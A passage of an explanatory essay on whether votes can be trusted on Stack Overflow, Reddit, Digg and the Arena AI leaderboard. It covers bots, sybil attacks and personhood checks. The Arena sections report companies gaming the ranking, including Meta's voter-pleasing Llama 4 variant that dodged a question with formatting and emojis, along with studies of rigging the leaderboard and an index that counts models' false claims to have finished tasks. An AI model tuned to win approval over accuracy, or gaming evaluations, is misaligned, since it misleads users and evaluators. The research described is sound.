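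The company was right that when generated answers are rare, even a good detector accuses many innocent people. Someone suspended for a careful first answer is unlikely to write another. But the alternative was to judge every answer on its merits, and the original ban existed because volunteers didn't have time for that. Without a reliable way to identify generated text, the site had to either accuse some innocent people or leave more wrong answers up, and neither side had published the error rates needed to compare these harms.

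The strike ended in August 2023 with an agreement on what kinds of evidence moderators could act on. The ban stayed in place, and Futurism's *Stack Underflow* notes that it was still in force after the company introduced its own AI assistant.

### How far have questions fallen?

Reports of Stack Overflow's decline give very different figures, mostly because they stop at different dates.

| Month | New questions | Fall since November 2022 |
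|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 108,563 | |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 76% |
| January 2025 | just over 21,000 | about 80% |
| December 2025 | 3,607 | 97% |

The first two counts come from Pang and colleagues and the last two from Futurism. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'*, published in July 2026, still put the fall at nearly 76%. That matches the figure for the end of 2024, but the number of questions had since dropped by another six-sevenths.

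ChatGPT is very likely the main cause of the decline, because it answers programmers at once and never closes their questions as duplicates. But it isn't the only cause. TechRadar also mentions heavy-handed moderation, which many users found self-righteous, and Pang and colleagues think AI sped up a decline that had other causes.

The questions that remain are also different. Neha Sharma, a professor at Wharton, found that routine questions moved to AI tools fastest. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, previously unseen types of question had risen to 40.9% of posts, according to Knowledge at Wharton. That may make the site more useful, but it is bad for voting because fewer readers can try answers to a new kind of question in their own code.

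### Are the experts leaving?

Votes also depend on who is left to cast them. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that high-reputation users began leaving at an increasing rate after generative AI became widely available in 2022. Less established users had always tended to leave sooner, but their rate didn't rise in the same way, so the gap between the groups narrowed.

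Experienced users had been more loyal than others, but that difference was shrinking. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, newcomers seem to have left at least as quickly as experienced users did. This is a more modest finding than the headlines about an exodus of experts.

Ching's explanation is "signal compression", in which AI makes expert and non-expert answers look alike, so experts get less recognition for their knowledge and stop contributing. This applies the signalling theory from the Freelancer.com study to volunteers. It is plausible, but activity records show only when people left, so they can't confirm the reason.

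The acceptance figures from Kim and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. If askers could no longer tell experts' answers from a chatbot's, they should have accepted a smaller share of habitual answerers' answers, but the share rose slightly. Experts may still have felt less appreciated because they had less to do. By the end of the first year, habitual answerers were each posting about a quarter fewer answers than if the earlier trend had continued. Even with the higher acceptance rate, they had about a fifth fewer accepted answers. That alone could make someone who enjoys helping people, or collecting points, lose interest.

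Their departure makes the votes less reliable, whatever their reasons for leaving. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a difficult answer is correct. Thirty-one are experts who are right 80% of the time, and the other 70 are right only 45% of the time because the answer is convincing but wrong. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 89% of the time. If 20 of the experts leave, that falls to about 48%, even though the remaining 81 voters judge as well as before.

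These numbers are invented, and Ching studied people who contributed posts, not voters specifically. A high reputation also doesn't guarantee good judgement. But a very small group did most of the voting in the badge study, so losing a few of them could change the site's scores. When experienced users leave, the site also loses people who can edit and delete others' answers, which newcomers with free votes can't do.

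## What happens when the votes are fake as well?

A wrong answer can get the most votes because it convinces real readers, or because some of the voters aren't real. The scores look the same either way. More careful or better-informed voters would help when an answer fools its readers, but they would do much less about a program that votes as its owner wants, whatever the post contains.

Fake votes also do more harm than mistaken ones because they all go the same way. In the earlier example, 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average, about 61 choose the right answer and 40 the wrong one. If someone adds 20 fake votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only about half the time. With 40, it is right about 2% of the time.

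The voting rings on Stack Overflow needed several people, or one person patient enough to run several accounts. Software can now run far more accounts.

### Digg's two months

Kevin Rose launched Digg in 2004 as a site where users voted on links to news and other pages. It once drew around 40 million visitors a month. Rose and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit, later bought it back and rebuilt it. According to TechSpot (2026), the new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and shut down on 14 March.

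In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers noticed immediately that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Automated accounts arrived within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and tried its own tools and outside vendors, but "none of it was enough". Mezzell wrote that a site whose votes and comments can't be trusted has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

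The same statement named another cause, which was that Digg had underestimated how loyal people were to their existing communities. Persuading them to move and bring others along was harder than expected. *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, a Reuters report (Singh, 2026), also gave both causes. A post on X from Digg's side, quoted by the Daily Dot, said only that the company had not found "the right product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people want.

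A former Digg member writing on the blog Set Side B agreed that bots had been pushing content, but also resented the site's AI-written summaries and partly automated moderation. When the site closed, everyone's posts and votes disappeared without warning.

Mezzell's statement doesn't give the number of fake votes or real users, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure was due to bots. A company also has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to a lack of interest. But bots and a lack of interest probably made each other worse. Twenty fake votes double a post's total on a site where a typical post gets 20 real ones, but add only 1% where it gets 2,000. A new site is therefore easiest to manipulate while it is still trying to convince people that its front page is worth reading.

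### Why a vote on Reddit is worth more now

Digg attracted spammers partly because of its standing with Google, and Reddit now has a similar standing with chatbots. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both pay to use Reddit's discussions. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes Reddit as one of the sources chatbots cite most often, and reports that brands are planting disguised advertising there to get chatbots to mention them.

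One target was r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs. In May 2026 its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products had been secretly posting in the community so that chatbots would pick up the material (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 404 Media). The ban also shut out anyone with an honest question about the drugs.

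The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the campaign as *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026). The entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence, and the main evidence is still the moderators' account.

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said in *Reddit CEO pledges site will remain “written by humans and voted on by humans”* that people have long tried to do well on Reddit so that they appear in search engines, and that they now do the same to appear in language models. Suppose 500 people read a discussion, while 50,000 ask a chatbot about the same subject. If fake votes make the chatbot one percentage point more likely to repeat a planted recommendation, the recommendation will reach another 500 people on average. Those people may never see the replies from readers who disagreed with it.

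None of these reports measures how much a post's score affects its chances of being quoted by a chatbot, and votes may not always be necessary. Koebler later covered research in which 13 words of text from a site like Reddit were enough to make AI agents that retrieved them repeat spam fairly consistently. Votes should still help, though, because a chatbot is less likely to find a post that other users have downvoted or moderators have deleted.

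### Two million votes a day

In July 2026 Reddit said that its automated systems were cancelling close to two million inauthentic votes and catching about 25,000 planted posts and comments a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026). That is about 80 fake votes for each planted post or comment, although the votes weren't necessarily cast on them.

Two million is also about one cancelled vote for every 60 of the 121 million people who used Reddit each day in late 2025. Without the total number of votes, readers can't work out what share were fake, and the figure doesn't include the fake votes Reddit missed. If the system catches 90% of fake votes, about 220,000 a day get through, but if it catches half, two million do. Some of the cancelled votes may have come from real people. Huffman gave the same figure in an earlier post without describing in detail how the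 system works, as the advertising-news site PPC Land (2026) pointed out.

Reddit also reported that users were seeing 20% less spam in early 2026. Engadget reports this as a drop from the previous three months, while Social Media Today reports it as a drop from a year before. Reddit can only count the spam it eventually recognised.

### Looking for paid opinions from outside

Astroturfing is paid promotion that looks like the opinion of ordinary people. Some businesses sell votes and comments for this purpose, but outsiders struggle to tell a paid account from an enthusiastic one. Peter Vijeh tried to tell them apart in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, using 51,129 comments from six Reddit communities about knives.

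Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, used a small language model to find the brands named in each comment. Among the 987 accounts with at least ten comments, he picked out the 5% that named brands most persistently, giving extra weight to those that named the same brand each time. These 49 accounts made 11.3% of the brand mentions in discussions where someone asked what to buy.

To find out what chance would produce, Vijeh shuffled the authors' names among the mentions 1,000 times. Each account kept its number of mentions but lost any tendency to appear in buying discussions. The average share for the 49 accounts was then 7.9%, which differs from their actual share by about 50 of the 1,471 mentions. For one brand the gap was much larger, at 31% compared with 8%.

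The pattern is consistent with paid promotion, but a devoted fan would produce the same one. The accounts averaged four and a half years old and had posted in 66 communities, much like a comparison group. Vijeh concludes that the data show concentration but not who paid for it. The study also covers comments rather than votes, which are even harder to investigate because Reddit doesn't publish who cast them.

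### Why free accounts make newcomers suspect

Economists studied the underlying problem long before chatbots. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens to trust when anyone can drop an old identity and register a new one for free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everybody can look up the history of every name. After each round, a share *α* of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

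When names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 point now, by getting 2 instead of 1. In the next round they get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 points, provided they are still playing. Their chance of still playing is 1 − *α*, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

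2(1 − *α*) ≥ 1,

or in other words, as long as no more than half the players leave after each round.

When players can change their names freely, the rule fails. A player can cheat and register again under a new name every round, collecting 2 points each time because everyone cooperates with apparent newcomers. Established players can prevent this by cheating newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a good record. A new name then brings the same treatment as a bad record, so a cheat gains nothing by changing names.

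Honest newcomers suffer as well. When an established player gains 2 points and a newcomer loses 1, their combined total is 1 point instead of the 2 they would have had by cooperating.

Friedman and Resnick considered an arrangement in which everyone trusts newcomers until somebody cheats, after which nobody cooperates again. This works in theory, but a single troll or mistake would end all cooperation. They proved that if there is even a small chance of malice or mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce substantially more cooperation than making newcomers earn trust first.

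Stack Overflow used to require a certain reputation before users could vote, which was a kind of dues for newcomers. Letting people vote without that reputation has reduced the dues, at least if their votes count towards scores. But the dues model fits voting sites imperfectly, because it describes people who change names to escape a bad reputation, whereas someone faking votes wants many names at once.

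### The copying argument

Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied that second problem in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* ("sybils" are fake accounts run by one person). They treated a site as a network in which each account is a point, and a link from one account to another records how much the first has endorsed the second. A scoring rule uses the whole network to calculate a score for each account.

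Their result depends on two definitions:

- A rule is *symmetric* if scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the accounts would change nothing.
- A rule is *sybilproof* if nobody can create fake accounts, link them up however they like, and so get an account that ranks level with or above someone who used to outrank them.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, apart from useless ones that never rank anybody above anybody else.

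For the proof, suppose Bob outranks Ann on a site with 1,000 users. Ann creates 1,000 fake accounts, one to match each user, and has them endorse one another exactly as the real users have done. The site now has two identical networks with no links between them. Because the rule uses only the pattern of links, Bob's copy must have the same score as Bob. Ann owns the copy, so she now has an account that ranks level with Bob.

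This argument rules out complete immunity, but some attacks are still difficult. Copying all of Stack Overflow would take millions of accounts. Simple vote counts are much easier to attack because a single fake upvote raises the score, and the same is true of leaderboards that rank AI models by votes. The theorem also covers only rules based on endorsements alone. It doesn't apply to a site that also considers an account's age or behavior, though fake accounts can imitate some of that too.

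The theorem does not apply to sites that treat accounts differently from the start. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores measured from a particular trusted account can resist fakes. One such method treats trust like water flowing from the trusted account through pipes, each as wide as one user's endorsement of another. If genuine users' endorsements of Ann add up to 3 units, no more than 3 units can reach her fake accounts, however many she creates and however strongly they endorse one another.

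The total stays at 3 only if the site calculates the flow of trust through all the voters together. If it works out each fake account's trust separately, a hundred of them could have 3 units each, and their votes would add up to 300. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing systems.

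Someone also has to choose the trusted accounts, and a newcomer whom nobody has endorsed starts with no influence. Digg returned in May 2026 as a site for AI news. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that it chose 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media to follow, using the network of connections on X. Nobody could get on that list by registering new accounts, but it also left out most readers.

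### Thresholds and fees

A reputation threshold requires some effort for every voting account, but generated answers have reduced that effort. In the earlier invented example, someone posting answers without reading them earned 1.8 points per answer and spent two minutes on each. Starting from 1 point, they would reach the 15 needed to upvote in about 16 minutes and the 125 needed to downvote in about two hours and 20 minutes. A higher threshold would slow them down, but it would also keep more of the honest beginners from voting.

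As Stack Overflow's voting rings showed, accounts can also help one another over a threshold, which then mostly limits the first few.

Money is harder to fake than reputation, so charging people to join can deter some fake voters. In *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), a discussion of Digg's closure on the technology site Slashdot, one reader praised a long-running forum that charges $10 to join and, in the reader's view, has mostly kept out spam and bots. Another pointed out that somebody would still spend $5,000 on bots to advertise or to discredit the voting. At $10 each, a hundred accounts cost $1,000, which would put off a student collecting points but perhaps not a company with an expensive product to sell. As chatbots make votes more valuable, the fee has to rise to deter the same people.

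A fee lets a site trust newcomers immediately, but Friedman and Resnick had already pointed out that it keeps out people who get little from the site or can't afford to pay. *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (Windley, 2007) quotes them as saying that it may also exclude people who are "just exploring". On a question-and-answer site, these could include an expert who arrives through a search, notices a mistake in an answer and would have voted against it.

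Slashdot's readers also discussed closing a site to new members, or admitting people only by invitation and recording who invited whom. The record gives members a reason to be careful about whom they invite, but requiring invitations favours people who already know a member.

### Checking for a person

Reddit plans to ask suspicious accounts for evidence that a human runs them. Huffman announced the plan on 25 March 2026, along with a label for permitted bots. He said checks would be "rare" and triggered by signs of automation, and that Reddit might restrict accounts that failed. PPC Land (2026) describes three possible methods, which prove different things.

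| Method | What it can establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, which a person unlocks on a device, for example by touch | A human was probably present | One person can pass for many accounts |
| Biometric service such as World ID, which scans people's eyes | The account belongs to a distinct person | People must trust the service with a body scan |
| Government identity check by an outside company | A distinct, legally identified person | Highest privacy risk, and some people have no documents |

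Reddit said it would use government documents only where the law required it, naming the United Kingdom and Australia. It also wants outside services to handle the checks so that it never receives users' real identities. As Huffman put it in Slashdot's *Reddit Is Weighing Identity Verification Methods To Combat Its Bot Problem*, "we don't know your name but we do want to know you're a person".

Passkeys are the least intrusive of these methods and the least useful against fake votes. They stop accounts from running without a person present, at least when Reddit checks. But somebody with a hundred accounts can still cast a hundred fake votes by unlocking a device for each account. That takes more work than running a script, so it should discourage the largest operations.

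Several users told Huffman they would leave if identity checks became compulsory. According to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*, communities whose members depend on pseudonyms have historically resisted such checks. Someone asking about an illness, for instance, may not want any company to be able to connect the question with their face or passport, even if Reddit never sees either. People with sensitive questions have another reason to worry because, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), Reddit announced plans in October 2026 to make people log in just to read posts, partly to reduce automated traffic.

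Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users, but some of the people flagged will be genuine. In *Who goes there?*, Kellen Betts describes being banned from Reddit as a suspected spammer or bot after one day on the site. Reddit also planned to use readers' reports, including comments accusing someone of being a bot, to help decide whom to check. PPC Land suggests that hostile users could exploit this to force checks on people with unpopular opinions. Huffman's announcement didn't explain how Reddit would prevent that.

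### Proof of being one person

A personhood credential would show that an account belongs to one real person without revealing which one. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version in 2001, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An organisation would give each person a single certificate for each site or group of sites. The certificate wouldn't show the person's name, but someone who was banned couldn't get another.

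With a blind signature, a technique that David Chaum introduced in the 1980s, the organisation doesn't need to know which certificate belongs to whom. It works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. In one version, the organisation publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, gives back the original number.

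The person picks a random identifier *m* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the organisation *m* × *rᵉ*. The organisation checks that this person has not had a certificate before and raises the disguised number to the power *d*, which gives

(*m* × *rᵉ*)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*.

The person divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on an identifier that the organisation has never seen. A website can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and confirming that the result is *m*. This shows that the holder is entitled to a certificate without revealing who they are. If a person used a different identifier for each site, companies couldn't use the certificates to link that person's accounts.

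The mathematics hides who owns a certificate, but it can't confirm that someone is applying for the first time. To check that, the organisation issuing the certificates needs something that is hard to duplicate, such as a verified legal identity or an iris scan. This moves the privacy problem from the website to that organisation. People who lack documents, can't complete the scan or fear whoever runs the system could lose their vote.

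A permanent identifier also makes mistakes more serious. Someone wrongly banned today can open another account, but with a once-in-a-lifetime certificate they would need an appeal that works. The issuer would have to replace lost certificates without letting people collect spares. Owners could also lend or sell their certificates, or let a program use them. Forty fake votes would then need forty willing owners, which would be difficult but possible to arrange.

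Even a perfect system would establish only that each vote came from a different person. A wrong answer that fools most readers would still win a vote among verified people. Huffman left this problem out of Reddit's plan. He called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said the company was concerned with whether a human was behind the account. He left individual communities to set their own rules on generated text.

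In the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, researchers read each generated comment before posting it, so they could have unlocked a passkey for all 34 accounts. A personhood credential would have limited each researcher to one account, but they could still have posted the same invented life stories, and real readers could still have rewarded those stories.

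## Do votes on AI leaderboards reward style over accuracy?

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. It started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a question, and the site picks two models to answer it side by side. The visitor can choose the better answer, call it a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the results show what people reward when they don't know who wrote an answer.

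Hiding the models' names removes one bias found on Stack Overflow, where gold badges sway voters. But as on Stack Overflow, people can vote without checking whether an answer is correct.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visitors had submitted more than 10 million votes by June, and that Arena was earning $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Some of its customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks.

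### From votes to a ranking

Arena can't simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a single strength score. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

*eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*).

Arena finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes, then rescales them so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger model.

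Suppose A wins 60 of its 100 votes against B, with no ties. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

The gaps at the top of the ranking are much smaller. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A two-point gap means the leader should win 50.3% of votes between the two, and the difference was within the margin of error. The twelfth-place model had 1,489 points, so the leader should beat it only 52.6% of the time. A habit that wins a model a few extra votes in every hundred can therefore move it up many places.

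### How much do length and formatting matter?

The group that ran the site in 2024 introduced a correction called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds terms for an answer's style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the chance that A wins becomes

*e*^(*a* + *γz*) / (*e*^(*a* + *γz*) + *eᵇ*),

where *z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *γ* measures how strongly length sways voters. The computer estimates *γ* and the strengths together. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, *γ* absorbs that advantage, and long-winded models no longer get credit for it.

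LMSYS calculated *z* by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then putting the result on a standard scale. A difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The full version also has terms for headings, lists and bold text.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the regression measured differences in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That is equivalent to a rating lead of about 43 points, more than twice the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

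The correction moved some models a long way and others not at all:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus moved further when LMSYS controlled only for formatting than when it controlled only for length, even though the coefficients for formatting are small. Long answers usually contain more lists and headings, so when length is missing from the formula, the formatting terms capture some of its effect.

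These results don't prove that voters were wrong to prefer longer answers. LMSYS pointed out that an answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning, and style control then takes away credit the model deserved. The analysis used existing votes, and LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials later. Style control also can't detect errors, so it treats a true answer and a false one the same if they have the same length and layout.

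Voters also favour cheerful answers. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Once the formula included tone, emojis had almost no effect of their own. *From Lists to Emojis*, by contrast, found that human evaluators and AI judges were strongly biased towards emojis, lists, links and bold text. Emojis may seem appealing partly because they tend to appear in cheerful answers.

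The tone results also don't separate the effect of tone from that of accuracy. One of LMArena's examples of a negative tone is a response to a riddle that asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers with two sisters each. The response gives seven, but the correct answer is one. People who voted against it may have objected to the error rather than the tone.

Other leaderboards have the same problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also uses the Bradley-Terry model and corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Replacing the voters with AI judges wouldn't help much, because Feuer and colleagues (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

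### The Llama 4 variant

In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to please voters, not the version it released to the public. In a statement that Willison quoted that April, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

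In one of the contests, someone asked Meta's customised model what time it was, and it replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question, according to Surge AI. The model dropped in the ranking when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment.

Even without that correction, tuning a model for voters didn't guarantee first place. LMArena later released example data with its ranking code, as described in its *Arena-Rank*. In that data, the variant ranked ninth with 1,067 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,124. At those scores, the variant would have won about 42% of votes against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

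### Wrong answers that won

Surge AI also gives two examples of voters choosing a false answer over a true one. In the first, the winning answer placed one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* at the moment she first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

In the second, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so anyone who followed that advice would have nearly twice as much batter as the round pan should hold. The losing answer pointed out the difference, which a voter could have checked in a minute with a calculator.

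Surge AI sells evaluation services, so it has a commercial reason to criticise Arena. Two examples show that such votes happen, but not how often. The company also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to interpret, because a voter choosing at random would disagree with a reviewer half the time if picking between two answers, but three-quarters of the time if picking among all four buttons. Some prompts, such as requests for a poem, also have no right answer.

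Wu and Aji's experiment in *Style Over Substance* gives better evidence, because they knew which answers were wrong. They created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

The researchers then tried scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This made the language models' judgements noticeably more accurate, but *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports no significant improvement in the crowd workers'. Asking people to pay attention to accuracy may not help if they don't know the facts and don't look them up.

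### Are Arena's voters careless?

Arena has responded to such criticism mainly by cleaning up its data. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has removed votes from users whose choices look arbitrary since September 2025. That November it added a separate ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of questions. In May 2026 it began correcting for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, which it had noticed in a new kind of contest. Style control also seems to have become standard, since Arena exempted its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there. These measures remove noise and some biases, but none checks whether the winning answer was right.

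*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence that voters take the task seriously. It covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In pairs with a clear difference in strength, the stronger model kept winning about two-thirds of the votes that named a winner in 2024. If voters had been getting lazier, that share should have fallen towards half.

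Voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and rejections rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Harder questions and changes to the website didn't explain the rise. Chen and colleagues think people were comparing old models with the better ones they had used since.

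If people approved or rejected each answer separately, an unchanged model's score would fall every month. Pairwise voting, which asks people which of two answers is better, cancels out most of that drift.

The study doesn't show that voters prefer accurate answers, though. It defines the stronger model as the one with the higher Bradley-Terry score, which is calculated from the same votes. If voters always favored long answers to the same degree, the stronger model's share would be just as steady. Pickier voters may be better at spotting errors, or they may just expect better presentation.

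Arena has also started to measure things other than preference. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals from real work sessions, such as whether people download the files a model produces or express disapproval. Its Alignment Index, launched that October, counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

These measures are proxies too. Arena's "steerability" score, for example, rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to give credit for getting things right the first time.

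### Do some companies get more chances?

Honest voters can produce a misleading ranking if some companies get more attempts than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million contests and found that companies could test several unreleased models on Arena at once and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before Llama 4 came out. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

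Choosing the best of several results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each version's measured score is its true strength plus some luck, and the highest score probably includes good luck. If luck has a standard deviation of *σ*, the highest score among two equal versions will be above their true strength by 0.56*σ* on average, among ten by 1.54*σ*, and among 27 by about 2*σ*.

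Singh and colleagues entered the same model on the Arena leaderboard twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose its better score benefits from noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. Luck would then add about 15 points to the best of ten versions and 20 to the best of 27.

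That is much less than the study's most dramatic figure, a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. Elsewhere, the study gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is more than half the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. In Arena's estimate, that gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

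New votes remove the effect of luck but not real differences between versions. Arena considers it a good thing if testing helps companies find their best model. Private testing helps everybody if voters prefer the most accurate version, but if they prefer the longest or most cheerful one, it gives companies an efficient way to find that version instead.

Companies also receive the questions that visitors ask their models and could use them for training. Google had received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

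Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't prove that a model would gain as much on the live site. But the result suggests that companies can train for the kind of contest Arena holds without making their models better at other things.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said larger companies simply developed more models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They had begun investigating after noticing that one of their models was appearing less often than its rivals.

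Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on private tests, perhaps three at a time per company, and a rule that all scores be public. Arena didn't adopt the rule, but in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until the models had received enough votes after release.

### How easily could someone rig the ranking?

Rigging is a separate problem, because the people doing it want the ranking to be wrong. They can try using fake accounts, but Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, argue that the Bradley-Terry model also has weaknesses. In effect, it ranks competitors the same way as the Borda count, an old election method that gives candidates points for every rival a voter ranks below them. Under this method, a third candidate can change which of two others ranks higher.

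For example, suppose three judges prefer pie A to pie B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Then someone enters pie C. The first three judges rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Even when nobody cheats, a model's place on a leaderboard depends on which other models take part, which questions people ask and how people vote on pairs that don't include it. In Arena's public data, removing one company's family of models moved some of the others by up to four places.

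Fleisig and colleagues simulated ways to cheat on a leaderboard, using a public set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Individual methods raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining two methods raised one model by 45. Most models gained much less, and only nine rose by more than ten places in the combined test. The easiest models to raise were just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

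The researchers didn't try any of this on the live site, where filters might have caught the added votes. They also allowed themselves up to 10,000 added votes, about a tenth of the total. The effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of existing votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million, so a tenth would be about half a million. Its specialised leaderboards, for tasks such as coding and search, are easier to manipulate because some have only around 100,000 votes.

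Defences can make manipulation harder without ruling it out:

- Sites can require voters to log in, and look for people whose votes always help the same model.
- They can limit how many similar models a company enters.
- They can group similar questions and give each group equal weight, so that a flood of one kind doesn't decide the result.
- They can change the formula so that results among weaker models count for less.

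Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the last idea. The largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also mention that two Pacific island states, Kiribati and Nauru, use related voting methods. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented successful tactical voting and nominations there. Nauru gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and the same tactics seem far less effective there.

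### What happens when models learn from approval?

Leaderboards use people's preferences to rank models, but companies can also use those preferences to train them. Wen and colleagues found that this training could make small models more convincing without making them more accurate. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples introduced a significant bias even when they made up less than 1% of the training set.

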